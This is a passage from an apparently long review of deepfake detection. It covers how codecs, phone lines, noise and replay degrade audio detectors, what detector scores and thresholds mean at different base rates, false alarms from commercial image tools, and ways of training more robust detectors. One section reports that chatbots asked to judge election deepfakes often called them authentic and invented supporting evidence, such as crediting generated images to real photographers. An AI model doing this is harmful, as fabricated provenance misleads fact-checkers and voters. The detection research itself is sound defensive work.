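Training data may explain why some detectors fail on speech compressed by neural codecs. Three of the seven detectors, including XLS-R-2B, were trained on real speech that had been passed through a neural codec and labelled "fake". On ASVspoof 2019, where all seven do well without compression, these three had average EERs between 18% and 30% under the neural codecs, compared with 6% to 9% for the other four. The detectors in the two groups also differ in size and design, so this comparison alone can't establish the cause.

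### One decoder for real and fake speech

In a neural codec, an encoder turns the sound wave into a short sequence of lists of numbers, a quantiser replaces each list with the nearest entry in a learned table called a codebook, and a decoder turns the chosen entries back into sound. Only the entries' positions in the table, called tokens, need to be sent over the network.

Many codecs use several codebooks in turn, each encoding the error left by the one before. Suppose the encoder produces the value 7.3 and the first codebook contains 0, 5 and 10. The nearest entry is 5, which leaves an error of 2.3. The second codebook contains −2, 0 and 2, so the quantiser picks 2, and the decoder receives 5 + 2 = 7. At a lower bitrate, the codec sends only the first token, and the decoder receives 5. Real codecs do this with lists of numbers instead of single values. The decoder has learned to make plausible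 speech from such rough information, so it fills in the missing detail.

A voice generator can use the same decoder as a compressed call. The tokens in the call come from a person's recorded speech, while in a codec-based fake a language model predicts them from text and a sample of the target's voice. In both cases, the decoder turns the tokens into audio in the same way and leaves the same kind of trace.

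Many codec-based speech generators are proprietary, so developers building training data often pass real recordings through a codec and label the results "fake" as a substitute for the generators' output. Training on these recordings rewards a detector for treating the trace left by the codec's decoder as proof of synthesis. If someone later sends a real voice message through the same codec, the detector finds that trace and flags the message as fake.

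Xiao, Lux and colleagues tested this reasoning in *How to Label Resynthesized Audio* (2026). They collected fakes from six codec-based generators and real speech, some of it passed through neural codecs. Two detectors built on XLS-R and trained on ASVspoof 5 had equal error rates of 8% to 9% on that benchmark, but 31% to 33% on the new fakes. When the real speech had also been through a codec, the rates rose to between 41% and 45%.

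They then trained new detectors on codec-based fakes and uncompressed real speech. One of these had an EER of 10.67% when the real test speech was uncompressed too. With compressed real speech, its error depended on the codec:

| Codec applied to the real speech | Did the training fakes include this codec? | EER |
|---|---|---|
| Mimi | Yes | 31.03% |
| EnCodec | Yes | 24.50% |
| DAC | Yes | 17.75% |
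| XCodec2 | No | 10.92% |

XCodec2, the only codec missing from the training fakes, did almost no harm. This is good evidence that the detector had learned to treat particular codecs as a sign of fake speech, though XCodec2 may also distort real speech less than the others.

Training a detector on codec-compressed real speech labeled "real" can reduce its errors on such speech but increase its errors on fakes from generators that use the same codec. When Xiao and colleagues did this with the codec Mimi, the error on real speech compressed with Mimi fell from 31.03% to 13.17%, but the error on fakes from CSM, a generator that uses Mimi's decoder, rose from 7.50% to 14.25%. A second detector showed a stronger trade-off.

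There was no such penalty with EnCodec and DAC, and detection of the matching generators improved slightly. EnCodec and DAC were built to compress sound faithfully, while Mimi was designed mainly for speech generation. The team suggests that this difference matters because Mimi's output may be closer to what a generator produces. Labelling DAC's output "fake", however, raised the first detector's error over all test data from 20.35% to 28.47%.

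Researchers disagree on whether ordinary recordings passed through a codec should be labelled real or fake, which makes some published results hard to interpret. In *What Survives the Codec Shift*, Xu, Li and Zhang (2026) trained four published detectors on fakes from six codecs and tested them on a seventh, DAC. The detectors had equal error rates between 15.7% and 28.2%, and at a threshold chosen on development data they missed 70% to 79% of the DAC fakes. But DAC can't generate speech from text, so those fakes seem to be ordinary recordings passed through the codec. Abdullah and colleagues would have labelled them real and counted the misses as correct.

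The same doubt applies to Xu, Li and Zhang's method, which removes the speech with a program that separates voices from music, then adds statistics about the leftover sound to an XLS-R detector. The EER on DAC fell to 6.1%, and the share of missed fakes to 27.9%. But a detector this sensitive to DAC's traces could raise many more false alarms when DAC is used to compress genuine calls.

Labelling isn't the whole cause either, because AASIST has the same problem without ever having trained on neural codecs. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, compressed the real and the fake clips of ASVspoof 2019 separately. For one test they paired compressed real speech with uncompressed fakes, and for another they did the reverse:

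H₁ = EER(compressed real, uncompressed fake)

H₂ = EER(uncompressed real, compressed fake)

A high H₁ means that compression makes real speech look fake, and a high H₂ means that it hides fakes. At low bitrates, DAC and EnCodec gave a high H₁ and a low H₂, so they mainly caused real speech to be mistaken for fake. X-Codec, an earlier relative of XCodec2, showed the opposite pattern and mainly hid fakes. This supports the suspicion that XCodec2 is less likely than other codecs to make real speech look fake, which would explain part of its good result in the table above.

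The researchers also measured where each clip fell in AASIST's internal representation, on a line between the average real clip and the average fake. DAC at 0.5 kbps moved the real clips close to the fakes and left the fakes roughly where they were. With both classes compressed this far, AASIST's EER was 63.47%. Low-bitrate codecs evidently leave marks similar to those of the older generators AASIST had learned from, so compressed real speech can resemble fake speech even when no codec output has been labeled "fake" in training.

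### Training a detector to ignore codecs

Abdullah and colleagues tried to make a detector's verdict independent of the codec. During training, they passed each clip, real or fake, through a neural codec and kept its label. The network was then penalised for describing the two versions differently. If z is the description of the original clip and zᶜ that of the compressed copy, the training procedure minimises

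total loss = classification loss + 0.7 × average of |z − zᶜ|,

where |z − zᶜ| is the sum of the differences between matching numbers. If the original gives (0.2, 0.9) and the copy gives (0.5, 0.7), the difference is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. The network can reduce this penalty only by describing both versions more alike, which should discourage it from using codec traces.

The team trained one version with all seven codecs and others with a single codec each. The table compares two of them with the same XLS-R network trained without compressed clips, and with XLS-R-2B, which specialises in codec-based fakes. All figures are EERs:

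| Test | No codec training | Higgs codec only | All seven codecs | XLS-R-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019, neural codecs | 6.92% | 5.39% | 5.15% | 30.23% |
| In-the-Wild, neural codecs | 23.53% | 19.34% | 23.44% | 27.77% |
| FoR, neural codecs | 41.93% | 30.93% | 9.82% | 51.20% |
| In-the-Wild, uncompressed | 8.28% | 7.28% | 18.04% | 1.32% |
| FoR, uncompressed | 11.35% | 5.65% | 2.24% | 1.01% |
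| Codec-generated speech, CodecFake+ | 21.81% | 22.65% | 31.28% | 3.67% |
| Codec-generated speech, Xiao and colleagues' set | 29.39% | 26.35% | 23.09% | 3.64% |

Codec training lowered the average codec error of the paper's network from about 24% to 13%. The paper's headline figure is a larger fall, from 28.67% to 12.77%, because it starts from the average of the seven published detectors, some of which also failed on uncompressed speech. Nearly all of the network's improvement comes from FoR. On In-the-Wild, the most realistic of the three datasets, training with all seven codecs left the codec error almost unchanged and more than doubled the error on uncompressed speech.

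The version trained on all seven codecs also had an EER of 31.28% on the codec-generated speech in CodecFake+, compared with 3.67% for XLS-R-2B and 21.81% without codec training. Some increase in error was to be expected, because a network that has learned to ignore a decoder's trace can no longer use one of the best clues to a codec-based fake. The size of the increase is less certain, because the paper gives the same 31.28% for a version trained only on the codec SNAC, and one of the two figures could be a copying error. Codec training helped a little on the fakes from Xiao and colleagues, but the specialised detector still performed much better.

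The rise in error on uncompressed In-the-Wild speech is harder to explain. It may occur because the codecs remove fine detail in which older generators also leave traces. A network trained to describe a clip the same way with and without that detail has to ignore it. The single-codec version trained on Higgs avoided this rise and improved on all three sets under compression, although its error on FoR stayed above 30%. It may be the better compromise for speech like that in In-the-Wild.

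Kim and colleagues changed the codec instead of the detector. They added small trainable layers to DAC, increasing its size by 1.75%, and trained them to preserve both sound quality and AASIST's classifications. At 0.5 kbps, AASIST's EER fell from 63.47% to 13.66%. RawNet2's EER also fell, from 25.74% to 13.20%, although the training did not use RawNet2. Sound quality was about the same as after similar training for quality alone. The method would help only if calling apps adopted such a codec. The researchers tested it only on ASVspoof 2019.

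### Telephones

Ordinary phone lines damage speech in older ways. Many carry only 8,000 samples a second, which removes everything above 4,000 hertz, and each codec along the route discards more. Sukhdeve and colleagues trained AASIST on uncompressed 2019 clips and tested it on the telephone task of ASVspoof 2021. They compared it with a very simple detector that uses only four measurements of the first formant, the lowest resonance of the vocal tract. The table gives the EERs:

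| Channel | AASIST | Four formant measurements |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7% | 21.6% |
| G.711 A-law (standard telephony) | 23.9% | 23.1% |
| G.711 μ-law (standard telephony) | 24.5% | 25.0% |
| G.722 (wideband telephony) | 26.0% | 22.4% |
| GSM (older mobile networks) | 35.8% | 22.3% |
| Opus (internet calls) | 36.8% | 21.8% |
| Public telephone network, end to end | 46.7% | 21.6% |

AASIST's error doubled between the clean condition and the public telephone network. The simple detector's error changed by only 3.4 points across all the channels, which suggests that a phone call preserves broad features of the voice but removes the finer traces AASIST uses. The simple detector was inaccurate throughout, however, with an equal error rate of 19.8% even on the 2019 test set.

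AASIST's EER of 23.7% with no channel is odd, because the same trained model had an EER of 1.73% on the 2019 test set. Both test sets use the 13 attacks that *Phonetically Explainable Speech Deepfake Detection* (2026) lists as A07 to A19, so unseen attacks can't explain the gap, although Sukhdeve and colleagues blame them. Something else must differ between the two sets or in how the team prepared them. The differences between channels are more trustworthy than the absolute figures, because every channel was tested with the same detector and attacks.

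### Noise and editing

In laboratory tests, noise is a smaller problem than compression. Li, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Measuring the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detection under Real-World Corruption*, tested ten detectors against 18 kinds of corruption. Most withstood moderate background noise, and errors rose substantially only near the loudest noise level tested, where the speech had about three times the power of the noise. Most also withstood even loud background music, although in *Deepfake-Eval-2024* detectors were clearly less accurate on audio with music.

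The laboratory test was much easier than detecting real deepfakes. Li and colleagues trained and tested the detectors on WaveFake, whose synthetic clips all imitate recordings of one speaker, and nearly every detector was almost perfect before the researchers degraded the audio. Real deepfakes with music also use unfamiliar voices and generators.

Small edits often did more harm than noise. Changing the pitch by up to two semitones or the speed by up to half caused severe errors, even when the speech still sounded good. An echo delayed by a tenth of a second reduced the accuracy of a detector based on wav2vec 2.0 to 56%, while one based on Whisper, a speech recognition model, stayed at 90%. Larger versions of Whisper were more robust, but each increase in size helped less. Neural codecs were again among the most damaging treatments.

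Li and colleagues found that removing low frequencies hurt most detectors more than removing high ones. This points to a greater dependence on low frequencies, although they interpret it as evidence that many detectors depend on high ones. They also found that detectors did poorly after Opus compression even at 256 kbps, whereas Abdullah and colleagues saw almost no loss at 96 kbps with a mixture of codecs that included Opus. The difference may arise because detectors trained on a single speaker are more fragile.

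### Replay through a loudspeaker

Anyone can disguise a fake by playing it aloud and recording it again. *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection* (Müller, Kawa and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 109 combinations of loudspeaker and microphone, using real speech and fakes from four generators in six languages. The best detector, which combines wav2vec 2.0 with AASIST, had an equal error rate of 4.7% on the original files and 18.2% on the re-recorded ones.

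Almost all the additional errors were missed fakes. The table shows the share of clips that the detector classified correctly at its usual threshold:

| Clips | Original | Re-recorded | Re-recorded, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bark | 82.6% | 40.7% | 56.9% |
| VITS | 82.2% | 53.4% | 65.8% |
| XTTS v1.1 | 100.0% | 66.3% | 76.2% |
| XTTS v2 | 100.0% | 59.4% | 73.6% |
| Real speech | 98.3% | 97.7% | 98.6% |

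Re-recording adds noise, but the team found that noise was not the main cause. When they added artificial noise to the original files instead, accuracy changed by at most about three points for any generator.

A room does something different from noise. It combines the sound with many delayed copies of itself, and these copies can cancel a fine pattern. Suppose a generator leaves a trace that alternates between 4 and −4 from one sample to the next, and a reflection arrives one sample late at 80% strength. Each new value is the current sample plus 0.8 times the previous one, so the trace shrinks to a fifth of its size:

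4 + 0.8 × (−4) = 0.8

−4 + 0.8 × 4 = −0.8

A slowly changing part of the voice that stays near 4 would instead grow to 4 + 0.8 × 4 = 7.2. The listener still hears the speech clearly, but the trace is almost gone. Added noise would only have covered the trace, and a detector could still have found it.

To retrain the detector, Müller and colleagues measured how each recording set-up changes a sound and applied those changes to the training clips. This reduced the equal error rate on re-recorded speech to about 11%. The measurements came from the same rooms and equipment as the test recordings, so the error rate would probably be higher if a fraudster used a different loudspeaker.

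Replay can also make detectors flag real speech as fake. Müller and colleagues warn that noise differs between the real and fake clips in some older datasets, including ASVspoof 2019 and In-the-Wild. A detector trained on such data can learn to treat poor sound quality as a sign of a fake, and then flag re-recorded speech whether it is real or fake.

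## What does a detector's verdict mean in practice?

A person who uploads a picture to a detector gets back a score or a label. What they can conclude from it depends on whether the threshold suits the new material and on how common synthetic files are among those checked. AUC and equal error rate are not enough to interpret a single result, because they measure how well scores separate real from synthetic files across a large set.

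### When the scores move and the threshold doesn't

If compression halved all six scores in the opening example, the AUC would stay at 0.89, but recall at a threshold of 0.5 would fall from two thirds to zero. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 would restore the original verdicts, but whoever runs the detector would have to know that the scores had halved.

Scores can also drift upwards. *A Sanity Check for Multi-In-Domain Face Forgery Detection in the Real World* (2025) describes a detector that scores every fake at 0.9 and every real image at 0.8. Its AUC is perfect, but with a threshold of 0.5 it labels every real image as fake.

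Zhou and Wang (2026), in *When EER Hides Deployment Failure*, measured the effect on speech. They took a published detector that combines XLS-R with AASIST, set its threshold where its two error rates were equal on ASVspoof 2019, and kept that threshold for other recordings:

| Test clips | EER | Real speech rejected at the old threshold | Fakes accepted at the old threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 | 0.21% | about 0.2% | about 0.2% |
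| ASVspoof 2021, media formats | 7.92% | 33.9% | 0.2% |
| In-the-Wild | 11.18% | 78.7% | 0.3% |

At its default threshold, the detector would have rejected nearly four in five real recordings, even though an EER of 11% makes it look usable, if worse than before.

Image detectors more often make the opposite error and label fakes as real. In *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated*, Yang, Goenawan and colleagues (2026) propose adding a constant to the detector's logit, the number that its final function converts to a score. A logit of 0 becomes a score of 0.5, and the detector labels anything below that as real. Suppose photographs have logits around −5 and fakes from a new generator around −1. The detector labels them all as real, but adding 3 to every logit moves the photographs to −2 and the fakes to 2. Yang and colleagues choose the constant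 using a small sample of the new material and do not retrain the network.

Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the order of the files, so it helps only where the ranking is already good. The mathematical justification also assumes that photographs look the same as before and that the new fakes differ from the old ones by one constant factor in probability. Taken literally, this would make the new fakes a subset of the old ones, which is unlikely with an unseen generator. The method is better understood as a practical fix for cases where fakes score too low but still above the photographs.

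Choosing the constant is easy with labelled examples but risky without them. Zhou and Wang tried a correction that assumes the quarter of new clips scored most "real" are real and the quarter scored most "fake" are fake, then puts the threshold between the two groups. On In-the-Wild, this cut the share of real speech rejected from 78.7% to 47.3%. But 96% of their ASVspoof 2021 clips were fake, so both quarters were mostly fakes, and the corrected detector accepted every clip. Rescaling the scores to a standard average and spread made the detector worse even on In-the-Wild, where it then rejected 89.9% of real speech.

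### One threshold for many sources

A fact-checker receives original files, screenshots and forwarded copies on the same day and has to apply one threshold to all of them. Researchers usually calculate an AUC for each dataset and average the results, which hides any shift in scores between datasets.

The six original files have an AUC of 0.89, and so do the six compressed files, whose scores are half as high. The AUC changes when the two sets are mixed. When the detector ranks the original real files (0.1, 0.3 and 0.6) against the compressed fakes (0.2, 0.35 and 0.45), only five of the nine pairs are in the right order, an AUC of 0.56. When it ranks the compressed real files (0.05, 0.15 and 0.3) against the original fakes (0.4, 0.7 and 0.9), all nine pairs are in the right order, an AUC of 1. For all twelve files together, the AUC is 0.83.

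Two groups proposed measures of this problem in 2026, and both named theirs Cross-AUC. In *Rethinking Cross-Domain Evaluation for Face Forgery Detection*, Luo, Chen and Liu (2026) test detectors on the real faces of one dataset and the fakes of another, for every pairing of five datasets, and average the AUCs. The average falls only from 0.905 to 0.881 for the detector Forensics Adapter and from 0.775 to 0.774 for Xception, an older one, although they describe the drops as substantial. As in the example, a shift that lowers the AUC for one pairing tends to raise it for the reverse pairing.

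Forensics Adapter had an AUC of 0.914 on the Celeb-DF-v1 dataset and 0.890 on DFDCP, but crossing the two datasets gave 0.980 in one direction and 0.665 in the other.

Nguyen, Radoi and colleagues (2026), in *When AUC Misleads*, combine the average AUC with the Wasserstein distance between the scores of real and fake files. This distance is how far the scores in one group must move, on average, to match those in the other. In the example, the real scores have to rise by 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 to match the fake ones, an average of 0.33. Halving the scores halves this distance to 0.17 but leaves AUC unchanged.

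On seven datasets, Nguyen and colleagues found that the ordinary average AUC overestimated performance on mixed material and that their measure matched that performance more closely. But neither the AUC nor the distance used in their measure shows where to set the threshold. A detector that scores real files at 0.8 and fakes at 0.9 has the same AUC and distance as one that scores them at 0.45 and 0.55, but only the second separates real files from fakes at a threshold of 0.5.

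### How often is a flag right?

If fakes are rare enough, most of a detector's flags will be false alarms, even with a well-chosen threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 10,000 images are synthetic and a detector has a recall of 71% and a false positive rate of 1%. It correctly flags 71 synthetic images and wrongly flags 99 of the 9,900 real ones, so 42% of its 170 flags are correct. At a false positive rate of 5%, it wrongly flags 495 real images, and only 12.5% of its flags are correct.

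In general, if π is the base rate, the share of synthetic files among those checked, then

share of flags that are right = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false positive rate).

With recall still at 71%, the share changes as follows:

| Base rate | False positive rate 1% | False positive rate 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98.6% | 93.4% |
| 10% | 88.8% | 61.2% |
| 1% | 41.8% | 12.5% |
| 0.1% | 6.6% | 1.4% |

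The best commercial image detector on *Deepfake-Eval-2024* had roughly the rates in the middle column, and 99% of the images it flagged there were fake because most of that collection was fake. On an ordinary feed, most of the images it flagged would be real photographs.

A low base rate can also reverse the ranking of two detectors. *Fusion Under Component Failure* compares an ensemble of several image detectors with a version of AIDE. At a base rate of 1%, about 57% of AIDE's flags would be right but only 13% of the ensemble's, because the ensemble wrongly flags real images more than nine times as often as AIDE does.

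A stricter threshold reduces false positives but misses more fakes. *Honest Fusion Evaluation for Cross-Domain Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports a combined face detector with an AUC of 0.946 on unfamiliar datasets. At a false positive rate of 1%, it catches 63% of the fakes.

The base rate also affects what a score means. Suppose a detector was trained on equal numbers of real and synthetic images and is perfectly calibrated for that mixture, so that nine in ten of the images it scores at 0.9 are synthetic, or odds of 9 to 1. If only one image in a hundred is synthetic, the odds at that score are 99 times lower, or 9 to 99, which is a probability of about 8%. An image would need a score of 0.99 to be as likely synthetic as real. Many tools nevertheless display their scores as percentages, which encourages people to read them as probabilities.

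### Real photographs flagged as fake

In spring 2026 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested five commercial tools on photographs of the war between the United States and Iran. Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026), in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, describe how the team took 15 authentic images from sources such as Reuters, *The New York Times* and Google Earth. It then used chatbots to make two edited versions of each. One had better lighting and a blurred background, and the other had a changed meaning, for example a missile hitting a ship. The table shows how many images each tool called AI-generated:

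| Tool | Authentic | Lightly retouched | Meaning changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScamAI | 6 of 15 | 93% | 12 of 15 |
| ZeroGPT | 3 of 15 | 80% | 14 of 15 |
| AI or Not | 1 of 15 | 87% | 15 of 15 |
| Sightengine | 0 of 15 | 27% | 5 of 15 |
| Hive | 0 of 15 | 27% | – |

NewsGuard's figures for Hive on the seriously altered images are inconsistent, so this section omits them. Of the 75 verdicts on authentic photographs, 10 (13.3%) were wrong.

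Three of the companies explained the false alarms. Dennis Ng, a co-founder of ScamAI, said that detectors generally need high resolution to recognise a real image, and that the company could tune its models for particular uses. Rawad Baroud, the chief executive of ZeroGPT, blamed resizing and compression, and added that unusual lighting, high contrast and blur are common in pictures from conflict zones. Anatoly Kvitnitsky, who runs AI or Not, also blamed low image quality. Hive did not reply.

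These explanations are plausible, since Gushchin and colleagues found that even mild processing made detectors perform much worse, largely because they flagged more real images as fake. But people who check war photographs will mostly have resized and compressed copies, so if the explanations are right, the detectors are unreliable on the pictures people most want to check.

Fifteen photographs are too few to rank the tools. A tool that wrongly flags 10% of such images would still get all 15 right about one time in five, so the perfect records of Hive and Sightengine don't show that their false positive rates are low. NewsGuard also used each company's free or cheapest model.

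The companies disagree about how to label the retouched images. Ng said that ScamAI counts any AI filter on a real photograph as manipulation. David Lissmyr, the founder of Sightengine, said that its basic model is meant to flag images that are wholly generated or heavily edited. Both positions are defensible, but a user who sees the words "AI-generated" can't tell which one applies. At least one tool disagreed with the others on 35 of the 45 images, so consulting several tools would often have left the user with conflicting verdicts.

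Blachez and colleagues also describe a case in which a detector wrongly flagged a real video of the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. He had posted the video, which showed him in a café, after rumours spread that an Iranian missile had killed or maimed him. Hive rated it 96.9% likely to be AI-generated, and social media users cited the result as proof that he was dead. Other pictures from the same café confirmed that the video was real. A filter or light edit seems to have blurred the background slightly and caused the error.

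### Chatbots as detectors

Many people ask a chatbot instead of using a detector. Between February and August 2026, researchers at the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, used AI tools to make false election images, audio and video, including a man stuffing ballots into a drop box and a forged government memo. They then asked popular chatbots whether the material was authentic. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that most got it wrong, even with images they had made themselves.

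Some of the wrong answers included invented evidence. Lawrence Norden, a co-author of the study, told Hendrix (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, that chatbots tied generated images to real events and credited them to real photographers. Journalists had already found similar errors outside a test. In a story carried by NDTV, AFP reported that Google's AI mode had called a picture of a fugitive Philippine politician authentic, but fact-checkers traced it to its creator and found that Google's own AI had generated it.

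GPT-5 did much better in the political deepfakes study than in the Brennan Center's test, but the study used older pictures that the model may have been able to look up. That result also measured only how well GPT-5 ranked images, while the Brennan Center asked it for a verdict on new ones.

A company that makes a generator could solve part of the problem by having its chatbot check for the labels that its own tools attach. California has required such labels since 2 August 2026, and Norden said that Gemini then began to read them, improved, and became more cautious when it found none. In October, Ahmed found that most chatbots still weren't checking for the labels (*Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law*, 2026).

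### What each error costs

A newsroom that trusts a detector's verdict risks publishing a fake that the detector missed. It also risks dropping a true story, or helping the story's subject deny it, because the detector flagged a genuine file. Newsrooms usually have only a few disputed files and some time to check them, so they can treat the score as a lead to investigate. Baroud advises journalists to combine a detector's result with reverse image search, metadata and the picture's publication history.

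Courts face a harder version of the problem, because a single file may decide a case and nobody knows how often contested evidence is fabricated. A detector with a recall of 71% and a false positive rate of 1% is 71 times as likely to flag a synthetic file as a real one, so a flag multiplies the odds of fabrication by 71. If the other evidence suggests a 50% chance of fabrication, a flag raises it to almost 99%, but if the other evidence suggests a 1% chance, a flag raises it only to 42%.

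A clean result is much weaker evidence. Starting from even odds, it still leaves a 23% chance that the file is synthetic. Both calculations also assume that the detector's error rates hold for this file, which is doubtful if it came from a new generator or passed through several apps. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* adds that a positive result reveals little about who made a file or why. A wrong verdict from the detector could free a guilty person or convict an innocent one.

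The harm a false alarm does at a bank depends on how the bank responds to it. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives a hypothetical example of 100,000 interactions, of which 10 are attacks, and a defence that stops 90% of attacks but also interferes with 1% of legitimate interactions. It stops 9 attacks and disrupts about 1,000 legitimate interactions, so fewer than one intervention in a hundred is justified. The defence may still be worthwhile if the response is mild. If each intervention is a callback costing $5 and each attack would have stolen $10,000 (both figures are invented), the bank spends about $5,000 to save $90,000. Freezing 1,000 honest customers' accounts would be much harder to justify. The paper suggests checking only high-value decisions, such as large transfers, where attacks are likely to be more common and a larger share of alarms would therefore be correct.

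Platforms handle the most files, and probably the smallest share of them are synthetic. At a false positive rate of 1%, a service with ten million real uploads a day would wrongly flag 100,000 of them. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* therefore argues that moderators should judge a detector by its recall at a fixed, low false positive rate. Removing a real post does more harm than sending it to a reviewer, so automatic removal needs a much stricter threshold. Missed fakes keep circulating, and users may trust them more if the platform labels other images as synthetic.

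### Ranking files for review

A detector too inaccurate to give verdicts can still save reviewers time. In the example with 10,000 images, a reviewer who checks the 170 flagged images finds 71 fakes, while 170 images chosen at random would contain one or two. Even with the 5% false positive rate, fakes are 12.5 times as common among the flagged images as in the whole collection.

This use depends mainly on the order of the scores, which AUC measures. The reviewers can start with the highest score and stop when they run out of time, so nobody needs to choose a threshold. DRCT is one candidate. In the *VendorBench-100* (2026) test, it ranked fakes above real images better than any other open-source detector, but it missed many fakes at its default threshold.

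Score differences between sources can still put the queue in the wrong order. If compression halves the scores, forwarded copies will sit near the bottom and nobody will look at them, so it is safer to rank files from each source separately. Checking some low-scoring files at random also helps reviewers learn what the detector misses. In the example, 29 of the 9,830 unflagged images are fake, so reviewers would have to check about 340, on average, to find one.

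## Can better training close the gap, or is there a limit?

Moving a threshold helps only when a detector already scores fakes higher than real files. When compression or an unfamiliar generator disrupts that ranking, developers have to change what the detector learns. They have tried changing the training images, the starting network and the choice of generators, and most strong detectors now combine several of these changes.

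### Degrading the training images

The oldest remedy is to degrade the training images in the ways that apps and networks would degrade them in use. During training, software randomly compresses, blurs, shrinks or adds noise to each image but keeps its "real" or "fake" label. Traces that vanish under compression then become less useful to the detector, so it has to rely on more durable ones. Because the software degrades real and fake images in the same way, the detector can't use the degradation to tell them apart.

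Sheng-Yu Wang and colleagues trained a detector on blurred and JPEG-compressed images in 2019, and newer methods go further. *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry by the team TeleAI-TeleGuard that trains on each clean image together with a damaged copy. It penalises the network when its scores or internal representations of the two differ. This is much like the codec training for speech detectors, which reduced some errors and increased others.

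The benefit of training on degraded data is clearest in audio, where training on simulated re-recordings cut one detector's equal error rate (EER) on replayed speech by about two fifths. Entrants in the image challenge attribute much of their robustness to training on degraded images, but most don't report its effect separately.

The obvious weakness is that developers can only simulate damage they have thought of. Hopf, Timofte and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge*, tested how much this matters for manipulated faces. They gave entrants 1,000 sample images with common kinds of damage, such as noise, blur and compression. The public test added less common kinds, including black-and-white filters and transparent overlays, and further methods of making the fakes. A private test added one more method and two more kinds of damage. The table gives AUCs for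 some of the leading teams:

| Team | Public test | Private test |
|---|---|---|
| ShallowReal | 0.922 | 0.917 |
| INTSIG | 0.890 | 0.882 |
| AntInternational | 0.923 | 0.869 |
| acvlab | 0.846 | 0.801 |
| Hit Virlab | 0.842 | 0.762 |

Training on common damage evidently can prepare a detector for unfamiliar damage, since the winner lost almost nothing on the private test. But AntInternational, which had led the public test, lost 0.054, more than chance would explain with 1,000 images. The public scores didn't predict which detectors would keep their performance. The private test changed both the damage and the fakes, so we can't tell which caused the losses.

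### Making fakes from photographs

Damaging real and fake images equally doesn't remove existing differences between them, such as the file formats and sizes that Grommelt and colleagues had to equalise by hand. Developers can avoid most of these differences by making each fake from a real photograph. They pass the photograph through the encoder and decoder of a generator such as Stable Diffusion, without running diffusion. The copy shows the same scene at the same size, but its pixels carry the decoder's traces.

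Chen, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Data Alignment Makes AI-Generated Image Detector Easier Generalizable*, found that these copies still contain more fine detail than the originals, probably because JPEG compression had removed some from the photographs and the decoder put it back. An existing detector, SAFE, flagged 93% of the copies, but far fewer once the team had removed a little of the finest detail. A detector trained on such pairs could learn to use rich detail as a shortcut for identifying fakes.

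Dual Data Alignment (DDA) corrects this in three steps. The software first makes the copy with the decoder from Stable Diffusion 2.1. It then applies the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG also uses, to both pictures, and replaces the copy's coefficients above a certain frequency with those of the photograph. Finally, it blends the result with the photograph:

new pixel = r × photograph + (1 − r) × copy,

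where r is a random proportion. If a pixel is 120 in the photograph and 126 in the copy, and r is 0.5, the new pixel is 123. The blend still has the label "synthetic", so the detector has to learn from a trace half as strong.

The best frequency threshold was half the range in each direction. At that setting, three quarters of the coefficients, including all the finest ones, come from the photograph. The detector must therefore learn mostly from coarser detail, which compression is less likely to erase.

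To measure the gain, Chen and colleagues trained the same network on plain copies and on DDA images. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on real and on synthetic images:

| Test set | Plain copies | DDA |
|---|---|---|
| GenImage, with every image saved as a JPEG | 86.2% | 95.5% |
| Synthbuster, nine generators | 85.2% | 94.6% |
| Chameleon, images that had fooled people | 62.8% | 74.3% |

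Recall on images from FLUX rose from 64% to 87%. The averages in the table match the paper's figures for individual generators, but some of its other averages don't. The training set was small, with about 11,800 photographs and one copy of each, and the copies took only about 35 minutes to make.

The detector's accuracy still depends on which decoder made its training images. It caught 99.8% of copies from the decoder it had trained on, but 73.9% of copies from Stable Diffusion 3.5's decoder.

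Li, Yang and colleagues argue in *Reduce the Artifact Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) that any single way of making copies covers too few kinds of trace. They trained one detector on decoder copies and another on photographs degraded by software and then restored by a GAN. The first did better on images from diffusion models, and the second on images from GANs.

A single detector trained on both kinds of copy didn't combine their strengths, and on several test sets it did noticeably worse than the better of the two detectors trained on only one kind. The team blames conflict between the two kinds, because a change to the network that helps with one may hurt with the other. Their measurements support this only weakly. On a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical), the changes that would help with each kind had an average similarity of 0.015, so they were mostly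 unrelated. The team's remedy is to train a separate detector on each kind and then learn how to combine the two.

### The starting network

Most developers now build an image detector by taking a network that has already learned general visual features from a huge image collection and adjusting a small part of it. *Learning Continuous Source Responses for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (September 2026), from the Chinese company Ant Group and several research institutions, shows how much the starting network matters. It compares a new training method, CuRe, with ordinary real-or-fake training on four networks.

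All the detectors learned from the same photographs and Stable Diffusion 1.4 images, saved in the same format. The table gives their AUCs on AIGIBench, a benchmark with 20 sets of synthetic images:

| Starting network | Ordinary training | CuRe |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.749 | 0.801 |
| DINOv2 | 0.766 | 0.835 |
| DINOv3 | 0.823 | 0.890 |
| PE Core | 0.893 | 0.975 |

Replacing CLIP with PE Core raised the AUC by 0.144 under ordinary training, while CuRe raised it by 0.05 to 0.08 on any one network. It isn't clear why the newer networks do so much better. They may describe texture more precisely, but they may also have learned from web images collected after synthetic pictures became common.

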